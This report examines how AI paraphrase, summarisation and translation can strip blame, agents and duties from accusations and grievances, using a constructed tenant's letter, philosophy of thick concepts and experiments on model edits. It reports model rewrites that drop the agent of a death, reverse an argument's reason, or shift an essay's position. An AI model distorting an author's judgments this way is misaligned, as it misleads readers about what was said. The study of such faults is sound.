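# When AI Paraphrase Weakens the Moral Force of Accusations, Grievances and Ethical Arguments

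## Evaluative writing and what a paraphrase does to it

People use AI assistants to polish, shorten, summarise and translate their own and other people's texts. Many of those texts pass judgment, such as a complaint to a landlord, a statement to a personnel department, or an essay arguing that some practice is wrong. An assistant can return a version that stays on topic and contains no false statements but leaves out most of the blame.

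In a constructed example, a tenant writes, "The landlord knew about the mould and let my children breathe it for two winters. That is cruelty, and he owes us an apology." An AI assistant paraphrases this as "The tenant expresses concern about mould in the property and requests a response."

The paraphrase omits the landlord's knowledge of the mould, so a reader can't tell whether he ignored the hazard or had never heard of it. It also omits the landlord himself, since the mould is now just "in the property". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists passive verbs and agentless nouns among the devices that favour whoever's responsibility they hide. The children and the two winters they spent breathing the mould are missing too. The charge of cruelty becomes "concern", which describes the tenant's state of mind rather than what the landlord did. The claim that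 he owes an apology becomes a request for a response, which he could satisfy by writing back to say that he disagrees.

A phrase-by-phrase check of the summary against the letter would find few errors. The tenant is concerned, the letter is about mould, and an apology is a kind of response. Brevity doesn't explain the loss either, because the summary has thirteen words and fifteen are enough for "The tenant accuses the landlord of knowingly letting children breathe mould and wants an apology." That version still drops the two winters and the word "cruelty", and "wants" is weaker than "owes", but it tells a stranger who is accused of doing what to whom.

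In this report, evaluative writing is writing that judges conduct, people or institutions as good or bad, right or wrong. Its moral force is what it conveys about who did wrong, to whom, how seriously and what the wrongdoer owes, and also the act the author performs by writing it, such as accusing or demanding. Neutralisation happens when a paraphrase removes or weakens that force but keeps the topic and most of the reported facts. The paraphrase of the tenant's letter is close to the extreme because it also dropped the landlord's knowledge and the two winters, which were facts as well as grounds for blame. A milder paraphrase would keep the whole first sentence and only replace "That is cruelty" with "The tenant is unhappy about this".

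*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that counting moral words measures moral force. The corpus contains German passages from parliamentary debates, court reports, letters to the editor and other genres, each with at least one word from a dictionary of about 3,000 terms that tend to signal morality. Annotators decided whether the writer was using moral values to back a demand or merely mentioning them. They counted a passage attacking a mayor who stays silent about child poverty, but not one about researchers collecting data on it. Only 18% of passages in most of the collection used moral values to back a demand, and 45% did in the part that experts reviewed again. By the same reasoning, the paraphrase "The tenant raises the issue of cruelty" keeps the tenant's strongest word but loses almost all of its force.

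The demand is often unstated, as it was in nearly half of the cases Becker and colleagues examined. One example is a complaint that women still earn less than men although Germany's constitution guarantees equality. The annotators spelled out the demand as equal pay. A summary that reports the pay gap but omits the constitutional guarantee no longer conveys the complaint.

Fidelity is the degree to which a paraphrase conveys what the original writer said, including the writer's judgments. It doesn't depend on whether what the writer said is true. If the landlord knew nothing about the mould, the tenant's charge of cruelty is unfair, but a faithful summary still reports it as the tenant's charge. An assistant that writes "The tenant calls it cruelty" is not giving its own opinion of the landlord.

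*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) offers a workable test of whether a paraphrase keeps the original's moral judgment. The test was built for comments on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote the comments to sound more open to the other side, and a second model checked whether each rewrite still blamed the same party about as strongly. Changes of tone and added hedges did not count as a change of verdict. The assistant's version of the tenant's letter fails this test because it blames no one. "I do feel the landlord treated us cruelly" would pass, but so would a version that left out the children, the winters and the apology. The test therefore sets only a minimum standard for a faithful paraphrase.

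### Accusation, grievance and ethical argument

The kinds of evaluative writing differ most clearly in what the author wants from the reader. Someone who makes an accusation wants the reader to hold a particular person responsible for a particular act. "The landlord knew about the mould and let my children breathe it" is an accusation whether the tenant sends it to the landlord, who has to answer it, or to a housing officer, who has to decide whether to believe it. Someone who expresses a grievance, either as the wronged party or on that party's behalf, wants the reader to recognise the injury and put it right. The tenant adds a grievance to her accusation when she writes that the landlord owes the family an apology.

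An ethical argument gives reasons to accept a claim about right and wrong. The tenant could have written one instead: "Landlords should have to disclose damp before they let a flat, because a family cannot see it on a summer viewing." This sentence states a duty and a reason for it, without blaming anyone or claiming that the tenant is owed anything.

Paraphrase can weaken accusations, grievances and ethical arguments in different ways. An accusation that no longer says who acted only reports that something bad happened. A grievance can keep both the person responsible and the injury and still fail if the claim to redress becomes a wish to be heard. An ethical argument fails when the paraphrase drops the "because" that connects its reason to its conclusion. "The tenant discusses the disclosure of damp and the difficulty of summer viewings" mentions both halves of an argument but not how one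 supports the other. Real letters mix these kinds of writing, so one careless summary can do all of this damage.

### The systems and the scale of their use

The assistants in question run on language models, which are programs that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model writes by repeating that prediction, a word or a piece of a word at a time. When it summarises the tenant's letter, it generates a new text with the letter as context rather than cutting the letter down, and "cruelty" reappears only if the model assigns it a high enough probability at that point. After the first round of training, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it further to make the kind of answer those people rated higher more probable. These people's taste in summaries and letters can therefore affect how a model words a judgment.

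Writing help is one of the main things people want from AI systems. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts that users sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in the week of 16 to 22 February 2026, and almost a quarter of them asked for edits to a text. The researchers work at Microsoft and the product is made for offices, so the figure reflects reports and emails more than personal letters. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers a wider public, puts the number of ChatGPT users above one billion and lists writing among the three leading uses, but gives no percentage.

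People do bring complaints to ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,288 logged conversations that concerned Australian institutions, companies or places. About one in six dealt with consumer services, including disputes over vehicle warranties and complaints about a retailer. The logs come from volunteers who shared their chats, so they cannot be taken to represent all users. None of these studies separates letters of accusation from sales emails, so we can only guess what share of writing help involves moral judgment.

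### Four tasks, and who relies on the result

An assistant may paraphrase when it polishes an author's draft, summarises one person's text for another reader, condenses the views of many people, or translates. The harm from softening a sentence depends on who asked for the paraphrase and who will act on it.

When the tenant asks for help with her own letter, she has chosen the paraphrase and can read it before she signs and sends it. If the polished version opens with "I am writing to express my concern about mould in the property", the landlord will take that as what she decided to tell him and won't know that a blunter draft existed. Human copy editors aim for small, targeted changes that keep the author's voice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this norm with the sweeping changes that models made to student essays. The tenant's power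 to reject an edit protects her only if she notices what the edit did. A person who is writing in a second language, or who assumes that official letters always sound like that, may not notice.

The situation is different when a housing officer with a full inbox asks for a summary of the letter. The officer chose the summary and relies on it, while the tenant may never learn that it exists. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI summaries of life-story interviews, notes that people often use such summaries instead of reading the full document. One man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction connected with his family. The summary presented his whole life as revolving around addiction, and someone who read only that would not have known to ask about the rest. The tenant faces the same risk, and although she might have agreed to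 a softer letter, nobody asked her.

Suppose a housing association has four hundred letters about damp and a manager wants them summarized on one page. The manager chooses and relies on the summary, but none of the letter writers can check it. One page can't hold four hundred separate accusations, so some loss is unavoidable, and whether the summary is faithful depends partly on proportion. "Tenants raised concerns about damp" would be fair if nearly all the letters were routine repair requests, but badly misleading if three hundred of them alleged that staff had known for years. It is harder to decide what the summary should say if only a dozen letters make that allegation. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in financial analysis, cites earlier findings that opinion summaries can amplify the majority's leaning and weaken the minority's, which suggests that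 those dozen letters are the most likely to be weakened.

Either the tenant or the landlord may ask for her letter to be translated into his language. Usually at least one of them cannot read one of the two texts, and so cannot tell whether the translation has weakened her verdict. Translation was the most common single type of request in the logs that Ma and colleagues analysed, at 9% of conversations, and they warn that users who don't know the language may struggle to judge the result.

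Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), which covers use of the company's assistant Claude, classes translation among the tasks that leave least to the model's judgment, because the source text largely determines the answer. That seems right for a gas bill, but a sentence like "That is cruelty" leaves the translator more choice. The translator may have to choose between a word closer to savagery and one closer to hard-heartedness or neglect, and each accuses the landlord of something different. A translator also can't justify leaving out a verdict by pointing to a word limit.

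### Faults that are not neutralisation

A paraphrase can go wrong without neutralising anything, most plainly by getting a fact wrong. If the assistant had written that the mould appeared last month, the tenant could point to her own words and show the mistake. Abdulhai and colleagues give a subtler example. A student had argued that because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. This reversal is a serious failure of fidelity, but a careful reader can spot it even without the original. Neutralised text is harder to spot because it usually reads perfectly well.

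Checks for factual accuracy miss neutralisation. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, discuss a news article that quotes campaign groups harshly condemning a US climate plan. A summary stating that the groups criticised the plan is accurate but leaves out the condemnation.

The opposite fault is adding a moral judgment the author never made. Subbiah and colleagues report a case in which a Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities and having few good experiences with white people, and a model summarized this as "hatred for white people". The equivalent for the tenant would be a model writing that she accused the landlord of poisoning her children on purpose. She wrote that he knew and let it happen, which is already a serious charge, but she might now have to defend one she did not make.

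Added moral framing also matters in practice, because crude attempts to prevent neutralisation can cause it. Liscio and colleagues asked media experts to explain why they rated some AI news summaries above others, then labelled the explanations. For plain summaries, 57.9% of the labels were for lost moral framing and 2.6% for added moral framing. When the model first had to list the article's moral words and then keep them, losses fell to 21.3% but additions rose to 23.4%. When a classifier trained on human annotations picked the words to keep, both figures were 2.4%, so reducing losses did not have to increase additions. The experts covered only 24 articles, and the model, Llama-3-70B, is an old one.

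## Where the moral force of a sentence lies

An instruction to keep the moral words helps only if somebody knows which words those are, and some in the tenant's letter are less obvious than "cruelty". She wrote, "The landlord knew about the mould and let my children breathe it for two winters. That is cruelty, and he owes us an apology." Much of the accusation is in "let" and "owes". To find out what a word contributes, we can change only that word and ask whether a person could accept the new sentence while denying the old one. If so, the new sentence makes a different assertion, usually a weaker one. If nobody could consistently accept one and reject the other, the change has affected only the tone, meaning the emphasis or attitude conveyed. The test works well for most of the letter, but it is harder to apply to what the tenant is doing by writing at all, and to "cruelty", where philosophers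 still disagree about the answer.

### Who did it

"My children were left to breathe the mould by the landlord" is awkward, but it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the tenant's active version. The passive only makes the landlord less prominent. Once the writer drops "by the landlord", a reader can accept the sentence and still deny that the landlord left them there. *To Protect and To Serve?* (2021), a study of how news outlets frame police violence, makes the same distinction between "He was killed by police" and "He was killed".

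Other constructions remove more. "My children breathed the mould for two winters" leaves out that someone let it happen, so a reader gets no hint that anyone could have prevented it. A nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun, gives "the children's exposure to mould". That phrase has no actor or tense, and it isn't a claim until someone puts it in a sentence. The claim will then usually be about something else, as in "The children's exposure to mould is a matter of concern."

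People blame someone less when the wording leaves out who acted, even if they can work out who it was. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. About half read that she "toppled the candle" and the rest that "the candle toppled". The two versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The first group rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second at 4.01. The first group also wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, and the second $689.

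Blaming her more doesn't seem to fully explain why the students charged her more. When the researchers told another 179 students that an independent panel had already rated her blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, those who read "she toppled" still charged her $153 more. But the panel's rating mattered far more than the grammar, since the average payment rose from $426 at the lowest rating to $974 at the highest.

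The last study, run online with 589 people, used the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume. Participants who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. The gap was much the same whether or not they had watched video of the incident.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant studies and confirmed their results with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. The samples differed in more than language, but the result is a reason not to assume that wording that softens an accusation in English will soften it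 equally in translation.

Wording is also evidence of what the writer thinks. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched someone cause damage and then described it. Those who thought it was intentional more often chose verbs that name a doer, and people who chose such verbs tended to want a higher payment. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, examined more than 22,000 posts to a forum where readers judge whether the writer was in the wrong. Writers who received different verdicts also differed in how often they used the passive about themselves or made themselves the doer. So a reader of "the candle toppled" has some reason to infer that its writer blamed nobody. If an assistant rewords the tenant's accusation that way, the landlord may infer that she blames nobody.

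In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 adults in the United States a short news story about a police killing in one of four wordings. Using the passive voice but keeping the officer in the sentence made no significant difference to how readers judged the officer. The two versions that never explicitly named the officer as the killer cut the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points. They also reduced support for departmental penalties by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%.

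Leaving the officer out of the sentence lowered the share of readers who held the officer responsible by 9 points. Telling some readers that the dead man "was reportedly armed" lowered it by the same amount, but had a much larger effect than the omission on support for penalties.

At the end, participants retold the story in their own words, and the researchers coded half of these retellings.

| Headline (shortened) | Said that police killed or shot the man | Used the active voice | Named no agent |
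|---|---|---|---|
| A police officer killed a man | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| A man was killed by a police officer | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| A man was killed in an officer-involved shooting | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| A man died in an officer-involved shooting | 76% | 38% | 29% |

Nearly everyone who read "killed in an officer-involved shooting" understood that the police had killed him, so a failure to understand this can't explain why they blamed the officer less. Some who read "died" did miss it. Readers also tended to repeat the grammar of the version they had read, and newsrooms seem to do something similar. In the six police departments whose statements Moreno-Medina and colleagues collected, vaguer statements went with vaguer coverage. They also found obscuring constructions in 35.6% of American television stories about police killings, compared with 28.8% of stories about civilian gun homicides with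 a known suspect.

These experiments used human-written news and accident reports, so they give only a rough idea of how much a softened complaint would hurt the tenant. They do suggest that an assistant does little harm by using the passive if it keeps "by the landlord" in the sentence, and that the usual advice to avoid the passive addresses the wrong problem.

### What he owes

The tenant ends by asserting a duty, "he owes us an apology". An editor might change this to "he must apologise", using a deontic modal, a word such as "must" or "should" that marks duty or requirement. These words differ in strength. "You should apologise, but you don't have to" makes sense, but replacing "should" with "must" makes it a contradiction. Changing "must" to "should" therefore changes what the tenant asserts. Training affects how readily a model writes "must", but the change weakens her claim equally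 whether a model or a person makes it.

"He could apologise" expresses no duty. "We would welcome an apology" expresses the family's wishes, which the landlord can disappoint without doing anything wrong. Even "he must apologise" leaves out whom he owes the apology to, which "owes us" makes clear. If he owes it to the family, he wrongs them by refusing, and they can release him from the duty if they choose.

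The meaning of a modal also depends on rules that speakers usually leave unstated, a point central to the account of modals that the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed from the 1970s. The tenant probably means that decency requires an apology. An assistant that writes "The tenant states that the landlord has a legal duty to apologise" makes her claim stronger and much easier for him to refute. "Should" is also risky to paraphrase because it can express an expectation as well as a duty. If she had written "He should have fixed this by October" and the summary read "The tenant expected repairs by October", the summary would have presented her reproach as a prediction.

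A sentence can also state a duty without saying who has it, as in "An apology is owed." *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) examines this habit in research on generative AI in higher education. A rough rule-based search found 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent. They included calls for assessments to be redesigned and outputs to be verified, with no mention of who should do the work. Nominalisations turned out to matter more. "Governance is needed" sounds as if somebody has taken responsibility, but the reader doesn't learn who will pay for the governance or enforce it.

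Sometimes the original author leaves a party out. Becker and colleagues give the example of a speaker in parliament who calls for stricter laws against racially motivated violence without mentioning whom the laws would protect. A listener can easily infer this, but a summary that shortens the call to "stricter laws" removes the words needed to infer it.

### Who vouches for the claim

A housing officer who summarises the letter for a colleague has to choose a reporting verb. In "The tenant says that the landlord knew about the mould", the officer asserts only that she said so. "Claims" asserts the same thing, but many readers will take it as a sign of the officer's own doubt. "Alleges" marks the statement as an unproved charge. That is accurate if the officer has only the letter to go on, and it makes clear that the tenant is accusing the landlord. It becomes unfair if the officer writes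 that the tenant "alleges" and the landlord "explains".

"Points out" has the opposite fault because it implies that the statement is true. An officer who writes "The tenant points out that the landlord knew" therefore endorses the accusation. If the officer writes "The tenant feels that the landlord knew", he is reporting her feelings, although she made a claim about what the landlord knew.

The position of hedges matters more than their number. "The tenant says that the landlord may have known" misreports her, because she said that he knew. "The tenant says that the landlord knew; we have not checked this" is just as cautious, but it leaves her claim intact and makes clear that the caution is the officer's. An assistant trying not to endorse an unproven charge can nearly always attribute it this way, without making the author sound less sure than she was.

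Small connecting words can weaken a judgment without changing any assertion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* includes "but" in its list of biasing devices, because a writer can use it to introduce a point and then undercut it. "The landlord has replaced the boiler, but the tenant complains of mould" and "The tenant complains of mould, but the landlord has replaced the boiler" are true in the same circumstances. Most people would expect the first to lead to an inspection and the second to a polite refusal. The test used here counts the difference as one of tone, but it could still decide how the complaint is handled.

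### What the tenant is doing

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that a speaker performs several acts at once. In one of his examples, someone says "You can't do that," and we can report what he said, that he protested, or that he stopped the other person. Austin called these the locutionary act (saying words with a certain meaning), the illocutionary act (what one does in saying them) and the perlocutionary act (what one brings about by saying them). When the tenant says that the landlord knew about the mould, she accuses him, and this may or may not shame him into apologising. A paraphrase can preserve her accusation, though it can't guarantee that he will feel ashamed.

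The substitution test fails here. Suppose the tenant sends the same letter to a friend, the landlord and the housing association. She is confiding in the friend, accusing the landlord and lodging a complaint with the association, although the letter has the same tone and would be true in the same circumstances each time. The difference between these acts therefore doesn't come from the content or tone of the words.

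The act of complaining has practical consequences of its own. Suppose the association's rules require it to answer a complaint within ten working days but set no deadline for feedback. Austin held that an act such as warning or ordering succeeds only if the hearer recognises it as that act, a condition he called uptake. So if an assistant sorts the tenant's letter under "feedback", she may not have complained at all as far as the association is concerned. Some speakers have this problem even without software, because listeners tend to mistake their orders for requests.

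An assistant can't always tell from the grammar that a sentence is a protest or a demand. In the German corpus of Becker and colleagues, 66% of the demands in parliamentary debates were explicit, but other writers are less explicit. One letter to the editor begins, "It is outrageous how arrogantly our politicians ignore the needs of our children." The sentence contains no "must" and no request, but it is plainly a protest. "The writer comments on politicians and children's needs" would be a poor summary, mainly because of the verb "comments". "Protests", "accuses" and "demands" name the act without taking the writer's side.

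### What "cruelty" adds

"That is wrong" would still condemn the landlord, but it would no longer specify what kind of wrong he had done. Philosophers call "wrong" and "bad" thin terms because they evaluate with little description. "Cruel" is a thick term, which describes and evaluates at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "selfish". An act can be bad in any number of ways, but it is selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over others. Similarly, a landlord who overcharges may act wrongly without being cruel, so replacing "cruelty" with "wrong" changes what the tenant asserts.

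The opposite replacement is the disputed one. Here the assistant keeps the description and leaves out the condemnation, as in "The landlord knowingly allowed the children to breathe mould for two winters." Anyone who thinks that this loses only the tenant's attitude needs an argument along these lines:

1. "Cruel" combines a description of an act with a negative evaluation of it.
2. The two can be detached, so that some neutral description fits exactly the acts that "cruel" fits.
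3. The evaluation expresses an attitude, which is neither true nor false.
4. A paraphrase is faithful if it keeps everything true or false that the author asserted.

If all four hold, an assistant can drop "cruelty" and still be faithful to the letter.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the classic account of the attitude in the third premise. In papers from the late 1930s he argued that moral words have emotive meaning, a power to express the speaker's feelings and stir the hearer's. On his account, to call something good is, roughly, to approve of it and urge the hearer to do the same. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare argued instead that moral judgments prescribe conduct. He also held that in some evaluative words the descriptive meaning is more firmly fixed than the evaluative meaning.

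Both accounts favour detachment, but neither supports the fourth premise. If Stevenson is right, the tenant uses the word "cruelty" largely to urge the reader to disapprove, and a paraphrase without that urging leaves out her purpose in writing. If Hare is right, the paraphrase has dropped her guidance about how landlords should act. Calling either loss "only attitude" is misleading. The fourth premise also conflicts with any idea of fidelity that covers an author's judgments as well as her facts.

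Detachment does have a practical attraction. Simon Blackburn, who defends it, discusses men who call adult women "cute". A critic wants to accept that the word describes an unthreatening, childlike manner but reject the admiration that comes with it. Blackburn argues that this criticism would be impossible if the description and the admiration were inseparable. Similarly, a mediator might restate the tenant's letter neutrally so that she and the landlord can agree on what happened before they argue about whether it was cruel. This is sensible as long as nobody presents the restatement as her letter.

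Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that facts alone could entail an evaluation. In her example, anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. By the same reasoning, an assistant that kept all the facts about the landlord would have kept the charge of cruelty too, even if it didn't use the word.

Hare replied that, by the same pattern of inference, anyone who accepted the plain description of a person would have to accept the contempt in a racial slur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with "lewd". A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. If the reply works, the tenant can't rely on her reader to get from the facts to the verdict, and a summary that leaves the verdict out has lost it. According to the encyclopedia, the reply isn't conclusive, since refusing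 to use a word doesn't show that the word is false of the thing. Hare's assumption is still safer for a summariser, because the landlord is the kind of reader who would accept the facts and resist the conclusion.

John McDowell argued against the second premise in 1981. If a neutral description fit exactly the acts that "cruel" fits, an outsider with no grasp of why people condemn cruelty could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thinks no outsider could do this, and he concludes that no such description exists. The word "cruel" seems to support his view. A dentist can hurt a child without being cruel, while a parent who reads a child's diary aloud at dinner may be cruel even though nobody is physically hurt. It is hard to say what cruel acts have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty.

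Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick concept" in 1985, described such concepts as both guided by the world and guiding action. Hilary Putnam used them to argue against any sharp division between facts and values. He pointed out that a historian may explain rebellions by writing that the cruelties of a regime provoked them. Replacing "cruelties" with "policies" would spoil the explanation. Similarly, "cruelty" in the tenant's letter explains why she is asking for an apology rather than a dehumidifier. On the view that Williams, McDowell and Putnam share, a paraphrase without "cruelty" loses part of her account of what happened.

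Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka give defenders of detachment a good reply by proposing that a thick term can combine a thin evaluation with a description that is only partly filled in. For example, "cruel" might mean something like "bad because of certain features of how the act causes or tolerates suffering", with the features left open. The evaluation is then a separate component, as Hare wanted. But nobody can tell which acts qualify without judging which features make an act bad, so McDowell's outsider still can't tell. This version of detachment therefore gives up the exact neutral equivalent in the second premise, which the assistant needed for a neutral paraphrase.

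Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues instead in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that the evaluation isn't part of what a thick term means. He holds that speakers convey it pragmatically, through the way they use the word. Some evidence seems to count against this view. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says that mocking an insecure person for amusement is cruel and then adds that there is nothing bad about it. That sounds like a contradiction, which is easy to explain if badness is part of the meaning of "cruel".

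The evidence on his side comes from terms that some people reject, such as "chaste". People who see no special merit in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". They are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?", even though neither attributes chastity to her. If the praise were simply part of what "chaste" asserts, a denial or a question should remove it. Opponents answer that a word could both carry the evaluation in its meaning and signal that the speaker endorses it, so that only the signal remains in the question.

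Väyrynen's view comes closest to saying that a neutral paraphrase preserves what was asserted. An assistant could, in principle, leave out the letter's condemnation without changing the circumstances in which each statement is true. The paraphrase would still omit something that every competent reader of the original understands from it. His examples also suggest why someone reporting the letter may feel that attribution does not distance them enough from its standards. If "Is Isolde chaste?" already seems to accept a standard, then "The letter says that Isolde is not chaste" may seem to accept it too. The usual remedy is to put the word in quotation marks, which keeps the author's judgment, whereas a milder synonym would change it.

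The philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel", but hardly any of their positions make it safe to drop the word. Foot's comes closest, but even on her view a paraphraser can drop it only if the sentence includes every relevant fact.

### From "depopulated" to "massacred"

A series of sentences usually credited to the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin challenges the belief that milder wording is more factual. The sentences describe what happened under Nazi rule: the country was depopulated; millions of people died; millions of people were killed; millions of people were massacred.

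All of these sentences are true, and the substitution test separates each from the next. A country can lose its population through emigration, so "depopulated" doesn't imply that anyone died. People can die in an epidemic without anyone killing them. Soldiers kill one another in battle, but few would call that a massacre, because a massacre is the slaughter of people who mostly can't defend themselves. Each sentence is more damning than the last and also rules out more possibilities. A writer who replaces "massacred" with "died" to sound objective gives the reader fewer facts.

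The series is weaker evidence for inseparability than it may seem. Someone who thinks description and evaluation can be separated can write "The killers deliberately put to death millions of defenceless people", which uses little or no openly evaluative vocabulary and loses almost none of the information. McDowell's argument is stronger for the tenant's word, "cruelty", than for Berlin's, "massacre", because only "massacre" has a fairly definite description that could replace it. The series does count against the more common practice of replacing a charged word with a vaguer one. "Concern about mould" describes the tenant's letter roughly as vaguely as "depopulated" describes the killings.

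Even the strongest sentence in the series, "Millions of people were massacred," is an agentless passive that identifies neither the Nazis nor the Jews and others they murdered. Readers infer who the killers were from the words "under Nazi rule" in the introduction. If an assistant reused the sentence without that context, it would keep the most powerful word, "massacred," but readers could no longer tell who was responsible.

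All the sentences are true, so their truth gives no reason to choose one over another. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in "Description as Choice" (1980) that describing something means selecting from the many true statements about it, and that an accurate description can still be a bad one because of what it leaves out. What counts as a good selection depends on its purpose. *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023) applies the phrase "description as choice" to Sen's own writing on democracy, which emphasises a desirable state that is possible but not yet common.

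A demographer estimating the size of a workforce may have good reason to write "depopulated". A contractor treating the tenant's walls needs to know which rooms are damp and how long they have been damp, and doesn't need the word "cruelty". But the housing officer deciding whether to open a complaint against the landlord needs to know that the tenant has accused him, and of what.

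## What experiments find when AI rewrites or summarises opinionated text

A constructed paraphrase of the tenant's letter shows how an assistant might lose an accusation, but not how often real assistants do. Researchers have studied this mostly with student essays, tweets and news articles. Their experiments suggest that models change a text much more than people do when revising their own work. The results are less consistent on the direction of the change, partly because a text can take a weaker position while using stronger words.

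### Letting the model write

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to use as much or as little as they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. Among people who had let the model write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without AI.

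The 68.9% increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 people without AI had written a neutral essay, about 51 in 100 heavy users would have done so. The estimate is imprecise because there were fewer than 30 heavy users. GPT-4o may also have counted some essays as neutral merely because they hedged.

A bigger problem is that people chose how heavily to use the model. Access was random, but 28 of the 55 people with access used it only lightly, and 12 people refused to let it write their essay. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to hand over the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite a survey in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 without access would avoid this problem, but including so many light users would probably hide much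 of any effect. The result is therefore good evidence that people who rely on a model hand in more neutral essays, but weaker evidence that the model changed what they would have argued.

The light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, wrote essays much like those written without AI. But advice can still affect wording. One light user asked the model how to improve a draft that contained the words "yes — money is not needed for happiness". After two rounds of feedback, the finished essay had "money is not strictly necessary for happiness". The word "strictly" makes the claim easier to defend but weaker. This is only one essay, and the writer approved every word.

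Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote without AI rated theirs. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, which suggests that authors may not catch a softened draft before they send it. The tenant might notice that a polished letter doesn't sound like her and still be happy to sign it.

### Editing a finished draft

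Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second experiment, which used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student drafted a newspaper opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, then revised it after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three fairly small models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revisions with the student's own.

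The students' changes typically shifted the frequency of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech by less than 5%. Models asked for a general revision cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. The essays about money had a similar pattern, with heavy AI users using about half as many pronouns as people without AI.

The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. On a scale where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Even Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 for its general revisions. Many of GPT-5-mini's were above 0.7.

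Missing pronouns can suggest that a rewrite has neutralised a text, but they don't prove it. The tenant's "he owes us an apology" identifies both parties, who disappear in "an apology is appropriate". But "the landlord owes the family an apology" has no pronouns and loses almost nothing. A change in the kind of argument is more worrying for someone with a grievance. In the essays about money, people who wrote without AI relied more on personal experience, while heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. The tenant has no statistics about mould, and her evidence is what happened to her children at home.

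One edit clearly neutralised the text, although nobody had asked for a softer tone. GPT-5-mini changed a student's phrase "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new wording omits the woman, and "involving" leaves open what the car did. It would still be true if the person who died had been a passenger and another driver had caused the collision. The phrasing resembles "officer-involved shooting", which lowered blame in the experiment by Moreno-Medina and colleagues.

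The same edit made the student's paragraph less balanced. The student had given arguments for and against self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5-mini kept the advantages but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. The edited paragraph therefore took a firmer position on the policy, while its description of the death was weaker. After reading the edited essays, Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the models tended to push essays towards support for self-driving cars. This distortion differs from the neutrality of the edited essays about money, and a check only for neutral conclusions would miss it.

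How much a model changes a text depends heavily on the request. Measurements by Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that asking only for grammar corrections usually limits the change, though they report that models alter meaning even then, as in the reversed argument about "perks" and "cons". They measured the distance between the embeddings of each draft and its revision, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's content. Without the expert's comments, Gemini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 on average and GPT-5-mini's by 0.051. For what the researchers called minimal edits, the figures were 0.347 and 0.240.

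The instruction for those "minimal" edits was to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, so a model that rewrote the text was following its instructions. Grammar edits moved the text about three times as far when the researchers attached the expert's comments, presumably because many of the comments asked for changes to the content. Asking the model to "correct the spelling and grammar" gives it much less reason to change the tenant's verdict than asking it to "make this better", although she would still need to check it.

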